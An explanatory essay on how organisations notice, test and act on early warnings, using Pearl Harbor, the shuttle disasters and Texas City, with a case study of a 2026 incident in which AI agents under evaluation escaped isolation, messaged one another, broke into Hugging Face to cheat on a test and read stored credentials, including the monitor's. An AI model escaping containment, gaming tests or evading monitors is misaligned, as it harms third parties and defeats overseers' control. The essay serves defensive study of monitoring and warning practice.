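# How organisations can recognise and test early warnings of danger from AI

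## What an early warning is and what it takes to use one

Early warning is the practice of spotting signs of a serious harm before it happens and getting them to someone who can prevent it. Intelligence services do this for military attacks, weather offices for floods and tornadoes, and health agencies for epidemics. In the United States, it became a separate profession after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Proctor notes in *The Warning Renaissance* (2024) that most of the writing on it comes from intelligence officers rather than academics. Companies that build advanced AI now face a similar problem. Their staff may be the first to see that a system can do something dangerous, and the company, like any government that oversees it, needs a way to find out quickly whether those staff are right.

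An *early warning signal* is an observation, made while there is still time to act, that suggests a serious harm is more likely than people had thought. The observation can be slight. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a textbook by a former US government warning analyst with decades of experience, includes a photograph, a fragment of information or even the absence of something, as long as it gives some insight into what an adversary is likely to do. For example, a tester might see that an AI model has sent requests to an address outside its test environment. This is an early warning signal that a colleague can check, even though nobody has been harmed and there may be an innocent explanation.

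A forecast states how likely an outcome is, often by some date. Unlike an early warning, it can come entirely from old trends. Warning analysts concentrate more on what is possible than on what is most probable, and most writers on the subject, according to Proctor's survey, think an analyst has to persuade somebody to act. Someone who has just seen a reason to raise a risk from 0.1% to 2% therefore still has most of the work to do after making the estimate, whereas a forecaster would be finished.

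An early warning comes before an accident begins, so an alarm during one does not count. *Study in Indications Methodology*, a Cold War paper from the CIA's archive, makes a similar distinction between "strategic" and "tactical" warning of an attack. Strategic warning comes before the launch and rests largely on inference from what the other side is doing. Once the attack is in motion, detection devices can give tactical warning, which leaves a few hours to react at most. An automatic monitor that cuts off an AI system in the middle of a break-in gives only tactical warning. The general opinion that advanced AI is dangerous, even if well founded, is not an early warning either, because it contains no specific observation to test.

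### Signal and noise

The usual vocabulary for warnings comes from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), in which she tried to explain how a country with so many warnings could be so unprepared. She uses *signal* to mean a clue or piece of evidence about what the enemy will do, and *noise* to mean the mass of irrelevant, conflicting or misleading information around it.

The United States had many signals before the attack on Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers could read Japan's top diplomatic code, and the embassy in Tokyo was sending home very good political analysis. Watts (1996) lists these signals in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, in a chapter called *The Intractability of Strategic Surprise*, and then describes the noise around them. Earlier alerts had come to nothing and dulled people's reactions. The prevailing theory was that Japan would attack Siberia. Commanders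 in Hawaii worried more about sabotage than about an attack, and the Japanese had planted false signals.

News of Pearl Harbor reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck the Philippines, but the American commanders there still did not react with any urgency, partly because their intelligence service wrongly believed that the Japanese Zero fighter lacked the range to reach them from Formosa. Wohlstetter concluded that having a signal, perceiving it as a warning and getting people to act on it are separate things, and that people might reduce the uncertainties behind surprise but were unlikely to eliminate them. Later scholars of surprise attack agreed with her. An organisation that sets up a warning system should therefore expect fewer surprises, but still some.

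### Keeping score

Anyone who gives warnings based on noisy evidence will get some wrong. Weather forecasters sort their predictions into four outcomes, which the Developmental Testbed Center's *METplus Practical Session Guide (Version 5.0)* explains using rain. A forecast of rain is a *hit* if it rains and a *false alarm* if it stays dry. A forecast of no rain is a *miss* if it rains. If it stays dry, the forecast is what the guide calls a "correct rejection", though *correct silence* is a plainer name.

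Staff at an imaginary company report 200 worrying observations in a year, ten of which point to real dangers. A small team tests all 200 and passes on 20 as warnings, eight of which point to real dangers. Two further dangers arise that nobody reported.

| | The danger was real | There was no danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning given** | 8 hits | 12 false alarms |
| **No warning given** | 4 misses | 178 correct silences |

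The *base rate* is the share of reports of a given kind that turn out to be true, here 10 in 200, or 5%. It describes the reports as they come in, before anyone has tested them. The *hit rate* is the share of real dangers that someone warned about (hits divided by hits plus misses), here 8 in 12, or 67%. Forecasters often call it the probability of detection, as in Newcastle University's *Contingency Table*, a page on flood alarms. The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that no danger followed, here 12 in 20, or 60%.

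Readers who compare systems should check the formulas, because the names vary. *Hazards Assessment Verification for Heavy Precipitation* (2008), a US page on rain forecasts, uses "hit rate" for the share of all cases that the forecaster got right. By that measure the imaginary team scores 92%, but a team that never gave a warning would score 94%. In 1884 a forecaster named Finley reported that his tornado forecasts were 96.6% accurate. According to the Developmental Testbed Center, his peers pointed out that he could have reached 98.2% by predicting "no tornado" every time. Overall accuracy is therefore close to worthless for rare dangers, and one needs both the false-alarm ratio and the hit rate in its other sense, the share of actual events that were warned of.

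How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the consequences of a miss and on how much disruption each false alarm causes. The Australian weather research centre CAWCR gives the example of fog at airports, where the consequences of a miss are so serious that forecasters may be right to over-predict on purpose. Writers on intelligence disagree about how far this goes. One writer Proctor surveys holds that people forgive a false alarm much more easily than a miss, while others argue that repeated false alarms make everyone less attentive, as they did before Pearl Harbor. Both views can be right because some false alarms disrupt the people who receive them far more than others. One that two experts resolve in an afternoon is much less disruptive than one that stops a product launch.

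If someone acts on a warning in time to prevent harm, a careless record will show the warning as a false alarm. Someone therefore has to investigate whether the danger was real, and the record has to state what they found, not just whether harm followed.

*Lead time* is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. It should be judged against the time people need to respond. If a company takes two days to test a claim and three more to withdraw a system, a warning that arrives four days ahead is correct but too late to be useful. Waiting for better evidence makes a false alarm less likely but uses up lead time. Proctor reproduces a model of this from the US Defense Department's warning handbook, in which the room for preventive decisions shrinks as a threat becomes more likely and less ambiguous.

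### Four steps from sign to action

A correct warning can still have no effect, because several things have to happen before an organisation acts on it. Someone has to notice the sign and see that it might matter, and someone has to report it, often to people who would rather not hear it. Someone then has to test whether it is real and work out what it means, and someone with the authority to change course has to decide whether to do so. Each step may fall to a different person in a different department, with no one responsible for the whole process.

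If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time and the steps are independent, about 41% of warnings lead to action (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Perfecting one step raises this share to only about 51%, while improving all four to 90% raises it to about 66%. If one step succeeds only 20% of the time and the other three stay at 80%, the share falls to about 10%.

The doubtful assumption is that the steps are independent. In a real company, the things that discourage people from reporting a warning (an awkward finding, a launch date, a powerful manager) also discourage them from testing it and deciding to act on it. Suppose half of all warnings are welcome and always get through, while the unwelcome half pass each step only 60% of the time. The average pass rate for each step, taken over all the warnings, is still 80%. Overall, 56% of warnings now lead to action, which looks like an improvement,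 but only 13% of the unwelcome ones do. A warning that would force a company to stop something expensive is nearly always unwelcome.

Intelligence practitioners have long thought of warning as a series of steps. A CIA account cited by Proctor describes a "fragile chain of warning", in which a breakdown at any step can mean failure. Grabo recounts a meeting where someone recalled that analysts using her method had foreseen North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 and then China's entry into the war. A newcomer replied that they couldn't have done a very good job, since no one had believed them. Grabo called this unintentional humour, but her own standard was nearly as strict. She held that a warning does not exist until it has reached the policymaker and the policymaker knows it is a warning.

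Most writers on intelligence say the warner must also convince the decision-maker. Under the Defense Department's handbook, a warning need only make a decision possible, including a decision not to act. The handbook's standard looks more workable for a company. If testers succeed only when managers do what they recommend, they have a reason to exaggerate. And a manager who has looked at good evidence and declined to act has at least made a decision that others can examine later.

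### Clarke and Eddy's proposal

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy took these concerns well beyond military intelligence. Both had served on the National Security Council, and Clarke had been a White House counter-terrorism chief. They started from investigations after disasters, where they had noticed that an expert had repeatedly predicted the event and been ignored by the authorities. They call these experts Cassandras, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. Their cases include Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the Fukushima meltdowns, mining disasters in West Virginia, the Madoff fraud and Hurricane Katrina. The Cassandra before Katrina was Ivor van Heerden of Louisiana State University, who modelled storm surges and concluded that the New Orleans levees could not withstand a hurricane of that strength.

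Clarke and Eddy divide the response to such a warning into hearing it, believing it and acting on it, and they find each step difficult. People discount what has never happened before. Responsibility is also divided among so many people that nobody feels obliged to act. According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke's example of this was the credit agency Equifax, where a data scientist repeatedly said that the firm was vulnerable to hackers, and several people shared responsibility for acting on the warnings.

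The book contains a checklist for judging a warner and a plan for a National Warning Office in the White House. Clarke set two goals for that office in his own article, *Cultivating Cassandras*, in The Pennsylvania Gazette. It should create workplaces that encourage dissent and warnings from qualified experts instead of suppressing them, and it should develop a small cadre, drawn from every cabinet agency, to set up the procedures and information sharing needed to recognise "sentinel intelligence". Clarke and Eddy take this term from social science and use it to mean the ability to read danger in warning signs before other people do. The equivalent in a company is a *warning cadre*, a small group of trained experts who look for early warning signals and test them. Welcoming dissent mainly helps people report warnings, and a cadre helps the company notice and test them, but neither guarantees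 that anyone will decide what to do.

Clarke and Eddy began with disasters and looked back for people who had been right, so their cases cannot be used to calculate a false-alarm ratio. Ralph Gonzalez, a reader of the Gazette, commented that he could predict an economic crash for every major city on earth, be right about a few, and deserve no credit. Clarke and Eddy admit that most predictions of doom are ignored because they should be. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, a review of the book, adds that it offers no guide to ranking these threats against those from hostile states. The cases establish that accurate, expert warnings get lost, but not whether a cadre would have picked out the right ones at the time. Grabo's experience gives the proposal some independent support. She found that the most nearly correct judgements in a crisis often came from a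 minority inside each agency, and that bringing in more people tended to weaken a judgement.

Early warning systems are hard to run at AI developers. Their models' capabilities change within months, whereas specialists in national intelligence, by Proctor's account, say strategic warning covers the next six months to two years, and Grabo thought good warning depended on patiently building up knowledge of one adversary. A sign that meant little in one model may mean a great deal in its successor. Testing a model is also harder than testing a levee, because a model that can tell an evaluation from ordinary use may behave well only in the evaluation. A clean result then proves much less than it seems to. The nearest precedent in warning intelligence is deliberate deception, such as the false signals before Pearl Harbor. Developers are also under pressure to move quickly, so each day spent checking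 a report is time lost to rivals, and the person who decides whether to spend it is usually also responsible for the launch date.

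## Finding where warnings are lost: Challenger, Columbia and the Hugging Face breach

An organisation that wants to handle warnings better can start by studying a past failure, its own or someone else's. It can list every signal that existed before the accident and mark whether each one stopped at noticing, reporting, testing or deciding. These steps need different repairs. For example, a better alarm does little for a company if its managers overrule the alarms it already has.

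Whoever draws up the list needs a rule for deciding where each signal stopped. A signal stops at noticing if nobody saw it or nobody who saw it thought it might matter. It stops at reporting if someone was worried but the people who could check it never heard about it. It stops at testing if nobody looked into it, or someone did but misjudged what it meant. It stops at deciding if a person with authority had a roughly correct account and carried on anyway. Some signals stop at more than one step, and the list should include each of those steps.

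### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven crew members. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers had first found erosion on an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, and kept finding it on later flights. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned in an internal memo that the problem could cost lives.

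On the evening before the launch, with very cold weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The NASA managers who oversaw the boosters attacked their reasoning. The evidence linking the problem to cold was mixed, since gas had also got past a seal on a 75°F day. Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when contractors normally had to prove that it was safe. The engineers couldn't prove it, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the objection.

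The engineers had concentrated on the flights with damaged O-rings. William Rogers's presidential commission on the accident added the undamaged flights, which made the link with temperature much clearer. All four launches at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, against three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would have been about 1 in 300. The engineers had only a few hours to prepare, so it is hard to blame them for not presenting this comparison. But its absence means that the warning was lost at the testing stage as well as at the deciding stage, and then at the reporting stage, on its way to the top officials.

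On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Staff reviewing the launch film saw the strike the next day, two weeks before the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard. Foam had come off in 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had pictures, and managers had come to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. Three months before Columbia's launch, a large piece from the same part of the tank had damaged a booster, and NASA had kept flying.

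Engineers made three separate requests for images of the wing in orbit. Managers did not pursue them, and they cancelled an inquiry already made to the Defense Department. The engineers had to rely on a computer model built for much smaller debris. The accident board later observed that these engineers, too, had to prove the situation was unsafe. Managers had denied them the pictures that might have shown this. After the accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

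This warning was lost at the testing stage, largely because the word "maintenance" led everyone to think of the strike as a problem for after the landing. Some managers also believed that nobody could repair a wing in orbit, so they saw little point in getting pictures. The board concluded that a rescue by a second shuttle would have been difficult but might have been possible. NASA later founded a separate engineering centre that could make its own technical checks.

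### How a danger becomes normal

Before each accident, people who knew about the problem had let the shuttle keep flying for years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find that they had broken them. Her explanation was *normalisation of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of a known departure from the rules because nothing bad has followed yet.

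The shuttle's O-ring design did not allow for any erosion. When engineers first found some, they studied it and concluded that the seal still had a safety margin and a second seal behind it. The next flight came back safely. When they found erosion again, they generally compared it with the erosion they had already accepted, not with the original design, and accepted it even if it was a little worse. Each decision was based on a technical analysis, and nobody involved thought it was reckless.

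A safe flight is evidence of safety, but only weak evidence about rare disasters. If each launch had a 4% chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still be about a 38% chance (0.96 to the power of 24) that all 24 launches before Challenger's last would succeed. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers commission, had a more basic objection. The O-rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so erosion was a clue that something was wrong, and nobody could infer safety from it.

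Organisations sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, and one that never did would waste a lot of effort on imaginary dangers. Relaxing a rule is justified when someone has worked out why results depart from it and can predict how large the departure will get. Anyone reading old files should look for a limit that moved each time the results crossed it.

### Hindsight

A serious objection to this exercise is that once people know how a story ended, the signs that pointed to that ending stand out and the rest fade. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this *hindsight bias* in 1975, using a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that could have ended in four ways. He told some readers that one of the four endings had happened and asked how likely each had been beforehand. They gave that ending higher odds than readers who had not been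 told an ending, and most did not realise that the knowledge had influenced them.

Wohlstetter had made a similar point about Pearl Harbor, where the signals looked clear only after the attack. Vaughan applied this to Challenger, arguing that the signals at the time were weak, mixed (a flight with erosion and then some without) or so routine that they no longer alarmed anyone. Listing only the signals that proved correct makes everyone who missed them look foolish.

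So for each signal, the list should also record what the people who had it knew that day, based on documents from the time, how many similar signals had been false alarms, and what a check would have required. This information reflects badly on Columbia's managers, because images of the wing would have been worth having even if the foam had turned out to be harmless. An organisation can also mix the old signals with harmless ones from the same months and ask colleagues who don't know the case which ones they would have pursued. If they can't pick out the signals that mattered, it is probably a mistake to blame the people who missed them.

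### The signals before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has now published enough for outsiders to draw up such a list. In the summer of 2026, it was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran them as *agents*, AI systems that use tools and work through long tasks with little human direction. The test environment was meant to keep them off the internet, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers.

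Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26, 2026. The e-mails in the first row come from *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a September 2026 New York Times investigation by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman. The last column is this report's judgement, and OpenAI does not sort the signals this way.

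| Date (2026) | Signal | What people did with it | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before the breach | Two employees e-mailed executives that the newest models lacked proper monitoring during tests | Executives answered that the tests had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time | Deciding, apparently without testing |
| From May 12 | Agents that should have been working alone left messages for one another on a shared internal service | Nothing, as far as OpenAI reports, for about two weeks | Noticing |
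| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using this "message board", and saw agents on the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the message board | Reporting |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and the message board, but on-call staff let the evaluation run | Deciding |
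| July 4 to 7 | The shared service failed, and responders found signs of a takeover | Staff closed the known holes, rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations | Testing |
| **July 11 to 13** | **Agents broke into Hugging Face** | | |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a breach, without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data | Noticing |
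| July 19 to 20 | A new alert pointed to unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the evaluations, and found evidence on July 20 that linked the agents to Hugging Face | Got through, nine days after the breach began |

The e-mails are the earliest warning here and the hardest to assess. The reporters saw the messages, but the claim that no new security measures followed comes from the two anonymous employees. The article discloses that the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. In the fuller text that the Indian outlet DT Next carried, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was committed to safety, took any security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also said that OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. His reply, as reported, does not dispute the e-mails.

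OpenAI has since confirmed something close to what the two employees were worried about. Its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with the technical report, acknowledges that its monitors for models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations that led to the breach, although they already covered many training runs. An executive could have tested the employees' claim by asking for a list of evaluations without a monitor. Instead, the employees say, the answer they got was about the release schedule, which had no bearing on whether they were right.

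Some old complaints about security don't belong in the table. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), five people said that staff had taken concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board, in some cases before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. The staff feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get hold of the company's secrets, which is a different danger from agents getting out of a test. Their complaints may help explain how the company treated warnings in general, but counting them as signals of this breach would make it look more predictable than it was.

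The late-May observation shows how loosely people talk about what a company "knew". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet, but it was one team that knew. OpenAI has not described what that team did next, so "reporting" in the table is an inference, though the company concedes weaknesses in how it escalated early signs. The same thing seems to have happened a month later. The responders of June 27 had identified the message board, but on July 5 the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of it.

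The June 27 decision to let the evaluation continue now looks the worst, because the breach was still two weeks away, the alert had worked, and staff had correctly traced its cause. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision. A plausible one is that the test asked agents to attack software, so signs of an attack may have seemed like the test working as intended. A reviewer who knows that a breach followed could overlook this possibility.

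Even so, the decision is hard to defend given what the responders knew that day. Agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages and using a shared service to move around the network, so the isolation had failed, whatever the agents were trying to do. It would have been well worth pausing one evaluation for a day or two to find out how badly it had failed.

The events of early July suggest, however, that a pause might not have been enough. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5. Staff revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and told the software's maker about one of them. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. The responders had worked out how the agents got in and had closed that route, but they had not asked what agents would do the next time they got stuck on a task. When that happened,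 the agents looked for another way out. In a later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says that it first understood the Hugging Face breach "primarily as a security issue". That label seems to have had a similar effect to "maintenance" at NASA, in that people fixed the kind of problem they thought they had.

This makes the testing step in July at least as important as the decision in June. The late-May team, the June responders and the July responders each saw a problem that looked manageable by itself. If they had pooled what they knew, they would have seen agents repeatedly evading their restrictions over six weeks.

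Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 came from outside OpenAI and was the hardest signal to interpret at the time. Any customer would have asked about its own data. OpenAI's staff had no obvious reason to suspect their own test unless they knew that agents had been getting onto the internet, which some of them did. OpenAI responded much faster to the next alert, on July 19, but still took about five and a half hours to make its first moves to stop the evaluations. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.

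### What OpenAI says it would catch now

OpenAI has admitted part of this. In its technical report it wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered ...". In its blog post of the same day it wrote that they "should have". This is a much bigger admission, because it means that staff had enough to go on at the time, not just that an earlier response was possible. Neither statement claims that the signals could have prevented the breach, as Constantin's headline does. There was an earlier response, on July 5, but it did not prevent the breach.

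News summaries can also obscure where a warning was lost. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", which combines two separate faults. OpenAI's most specific claim of improvement deals mainly with missed signs. The company says its present system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the original breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

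That would be a useful amount of lead time, but the replay is an easy test. OpenAI says that during its investigation it used hindsight to improve its monitoring of similar behaviour. If the system in the replay includes those improvements, it was tested on the same incident that was used to improve it. The claim also comes without a false-alarm ratio, and a monitor that constantly raises alerts would catch almost anything. An incident in September is better evidence because the system had no information about it in advance. OpenAI says that its monitor flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

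The larger difficulty is that staff received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and let the evaluation run. Paging someone earlier helps only if that person responds differently. OpenAI has also changed how staff should respond to the most severe alerts. They should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that the shuttle engineers faced, since someone now has to show that it is safe to continue. The rule would have applied on June 27 only if staff had classed that alert as one of the most severe.

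The account of what staff saw and why they carried on comes mostly from OpenAI itself. The company hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but outside investigators did not check its report as a whole. METR and Redwood Research separately studied how the agents behaved. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the scope of that study as June 26 to July 13, which leaves out the observation in late May.

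A court may now examine that account, because California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The lawsuit alleges, among other things, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs before the breach. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI responded, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found.

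Fischhoff's experiment gives people reason to distrust phrases like "entirely foreseeable". The table supports a narrower charge, that the failure of the isolation was visible by June 27 even to someone who couldn't have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Those incidents could help settle how clear the signs were. If many of them came before July and did no harm, they would explain why one more seemed routine, and would be a textbook case of normalisation of deviance.

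### A table to fill in

The blank table below works for any past failure, including a *near miss*, an event in which only luck or a last barrier prevented serious harm. Near misses are often easier to study because the people involved are less likely to need lawyers.

It is best to start from the date of the harm, work backwards through logs, e-mails and tickets, then ask staff what was never written down. The third and fourth columns should come from records made at the time, and a different person should fill in the last column. If nobody can find out what happened to a signal, "unknown" is a more useful entry than a guess.

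| Date, and time left before the harm | Signal | Who had it, and what they knew that day | Similar signals that came to nothing | What a check or a pause would have cost | What people did with it | Where it stopped (noticing, reporting, testing, deciding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | | | | |
| | | | | | | |
| | | | | | | |
| | | | | | | |
| | | | | | | |
| | | | | | | |

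## Choosing which signs to watch

For weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on a shared service. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody had decided beforehand to look for contact between agents. A *sentinel indicator* is a measurable sign that an organisation chooses in advance because it tends to change before a harm occurs. That way, busy staff don't have to work out on the day whether something odd matters.

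An organisation can choose its signs in seven steps:

1. Name a harm.
2. List what must happen before it.
3. For each of these precursors, find something that staff can observe.
4. Measure how often it occurs when nothing is wrong.
5. Set the level that triggers a check.
6. Name an owner for the sign and a source for the data.
7. Retire signs that never inform a decision.

The first three steps come mainly from warning intelligence, the next two from public health, and the last two from process safety, the branch of engineering that tries to prevent fires, explosions and toxic leaks.

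### From a harm to a list of signs

The harm should be defined narrowly enough for people to agree on whether it has happened. "Loss of control" is too broad, but "an agent breaks into another company's systems during a test" is specific enough. To break in, the agent has to reach the internet, find a weakness or a working password, and use it. Each step leaves traces, such as requests to outside addresses, reads of stored passwords and log-ins from the test network.

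US intelligence agencies have worked this way since about 1948, when they began compiling *indicator lists* of what the Soviet Union might do before starting a war. In Grabo's account in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972), compilers draw on what any country must do before it attacks, on the military doctrine of the country they are watching, and on what that country did in its last crisis. They also make the entries specific, so a list may have a dozen entries for separate steps in calling up soldiers instead of one for "mobilisation of manpower". INSA's *Framework for Cyber Indications and Warning* applies the same idea to computer networks, where analysts break an expected attack down into indicators and monitor them continuously. For an AI developer, the nearest thing to an adversary's doctrine is a record of what its models do when they get stuck on a task.

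A useful sign also has to be rare when nothing is wrong. Pherson Associates' *IALEIA Webinar Indicators Presentation* (2012), a set of training slides for analysts, defines an indicator as a set of observable events that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the thing being watched for was happening. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any week that an agent is trying to get out of its test environment. Seeing a sign that is ten times as common in weeks when it is trying as in other weeks raises that chance to about 9%. A sign that is only twice as common raises it to about 2%, which hardly justifies alerting anyone.

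Grabo expected little from the lists by themselves. Even a major crisis would produce only a small fraction of the listed signs, and observers would detect fewer. The agencies had once sorted the signs by how long before an attack they should appear, but mostly gave this up. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had waited at the border since May, whereas the preparations to crush the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took a few days. A sign can therefore show that something is coming but not when. Grabo thought the main benefit might come from compiling the list, because it forced analysts to work through an adversary's preparations in detail.

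Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, applied a similar method to AI and named it after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Experts first identify milestones on the way to a major event, such as AI that could undermine democracy. They then map how the milestones depend on each other, and choose as "canaries" the ones that many others depend on. Cremer and Whittlestone called the method a prototype, and its main purpose was to give the public time to debate a technology before it arrived. It is a good way to decide which capabilities deserve attention, but canaries go out of date quickly. For example, they suggested watching for AI to become more useful for commercial tasks such as summarising text, which is now routine. A milestone also happens only once and has no normal level, so a company needs other signs that it can count every week.

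### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid shot out of a vent stack and caught fire, and the explosions killed 15 people and injured 180. Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a visiting BP executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), treats this figure as part of the problem.

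Injury rates mostly reflect frequent, simple accidents such as falls. A refinery can get better at preventing falls while it gets worse at keeping fuel inside its pipes, and Texas City apparently did. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and other releases rose from 399 to 607 a year. BP recorded these incidents but did not use them to manage the refinery. Relying on the injury rate was worse than having no indicator, since BP's senior refining executives considered intervening at Texas City but decided against it because the rate had improved.

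Process safety specialists distinguish *leading indicators*, which check whether safety measures are in working order (for example, the share of inspections finished on time), from *lagging indicators*, which record failures that have already happened. The Board recommends using both. The names can mislead, because the Board counts a near miss as lagging even though it may come months before the disaster. Under either name, a sign is useful as a warning only if it comes before the harm named in the first step and is connected to it. A worker's fall is not a warning of an explosion, because falls do not lead to explosions.

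The liquid level in that tower was a much better sign, and someone should have been responsible for tracking it. In the five years before the disaster, the level rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. The refinery's computers stored the readings, but operators did not report them, managers did not review them, and the program that should have caught them was not fully working.

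The tower also shows a weakness in the fourth step. Overfilling was normal there, so an alarm set to detect an unusual amount of it might never have sounded. A team should compare each sign with what the design allows as well as with the sign's past levels. Feynman objected to treating O-ring erosion as normal for the same reason.

After the disaster, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP's senior executives to adopt new indicators of safety performance. One indicator from medicine transfers well to offices. *Early warnings, weak signals and learning from healthcare disasters* (Macrae, 2014) recommends looking for workarounds, the unofficial ways staff get a job done when the official way is too slow. At an AI developer, a workaround might be an engineer switching off a monitor to finish an evaluation on time.

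### Normal levels and false alarms

To track flu without trying to count every case, health agencies use *sentinel surveillance*, in which a chosen set of clinics reports flu-like illness every week. The agencies learn what is normal for the time of year and can spot an early rise. The set has to stay much the same, because adding clinics would raise the count even if no more people fell ill.

An AI developer can do something similar. Suppose that agents normally read a password they don't need in about 2 of every 10,000 runs, and that the company makes 10,000 runs a week. This week it happened 9 times. If the events are independent, the weekly count should roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* events in a week with an average of 2 is e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k!. Adding this up for every *k* from 0 to 8 gives about 99.976%, so the chance of 9 or more in a normal week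 is about 0.024%, or 1 in 4,200.

This result makes chance a poor explanation, but it does not make danger the best one. The first things to check are dull:

- **The number of runs.** If the company made 30,000 runs this week, it should expect 6 events, and 9 or more would occur in about 15% of normal weeks.
- **Whether the events are separate.** One faulty task can trip up many agents. If the sign always came in groups of three, three groups in a week would have about a 3% chance.
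- **The normal level itself.** A team that has watched for only one week and counted 2 can't rule out a true average of 4, which would produce 9 or more about 2% of the time.

If none of these explains the rise, someone should read the nine records. They should be filed by the date each event happened, as Grabo advised, because late reports can make a slow trend look sudden.

The fifth step turns this calculation into a rule. Suppose the company wants a check whenever the weekly count reaches a level that it would reach in fewer than 1% of normal weeks. With an average of 2 events a week, six or more would occur in 1.7% of normal weeks and seven or more in 0.5%, so the company runs a check at seven or more.

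Each added sign brings more false alarms. If a company checks 50 signs every week, and each has a 1% chance of passing its alarm level in a normal week, it will get about 26 false alarms a year (50 × 52 × 0.01). At least one sign would give a false alarm in about two weeks out of five. The company could spend an afternoon checking each alarm, but after 25 false ones, people would probably spend less time on the next.

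One remedy is to set a stricter level for each alarm. At 0.1%, the fifty signs would give only two or three false alarms a year, but the password alarm would need nine events instead of seven. If a real problem tripled the rate to 6 a week, an alarm set at seven would have a 39% chance of catching it in any given week, compared with 15% for an alarm set at nine. Watching five signs at the 1% level would also give two or three false alarms a year, without making each alarm less sensitive. Cutting the list is usually better, if the remaining signs are well chosen. Grabo's lists were long, and she kept signs that observers would probably never detect, in case they got lucky. A long list is fine for helping people recognise what they come across, but a list for automatic alarms needs to be short.

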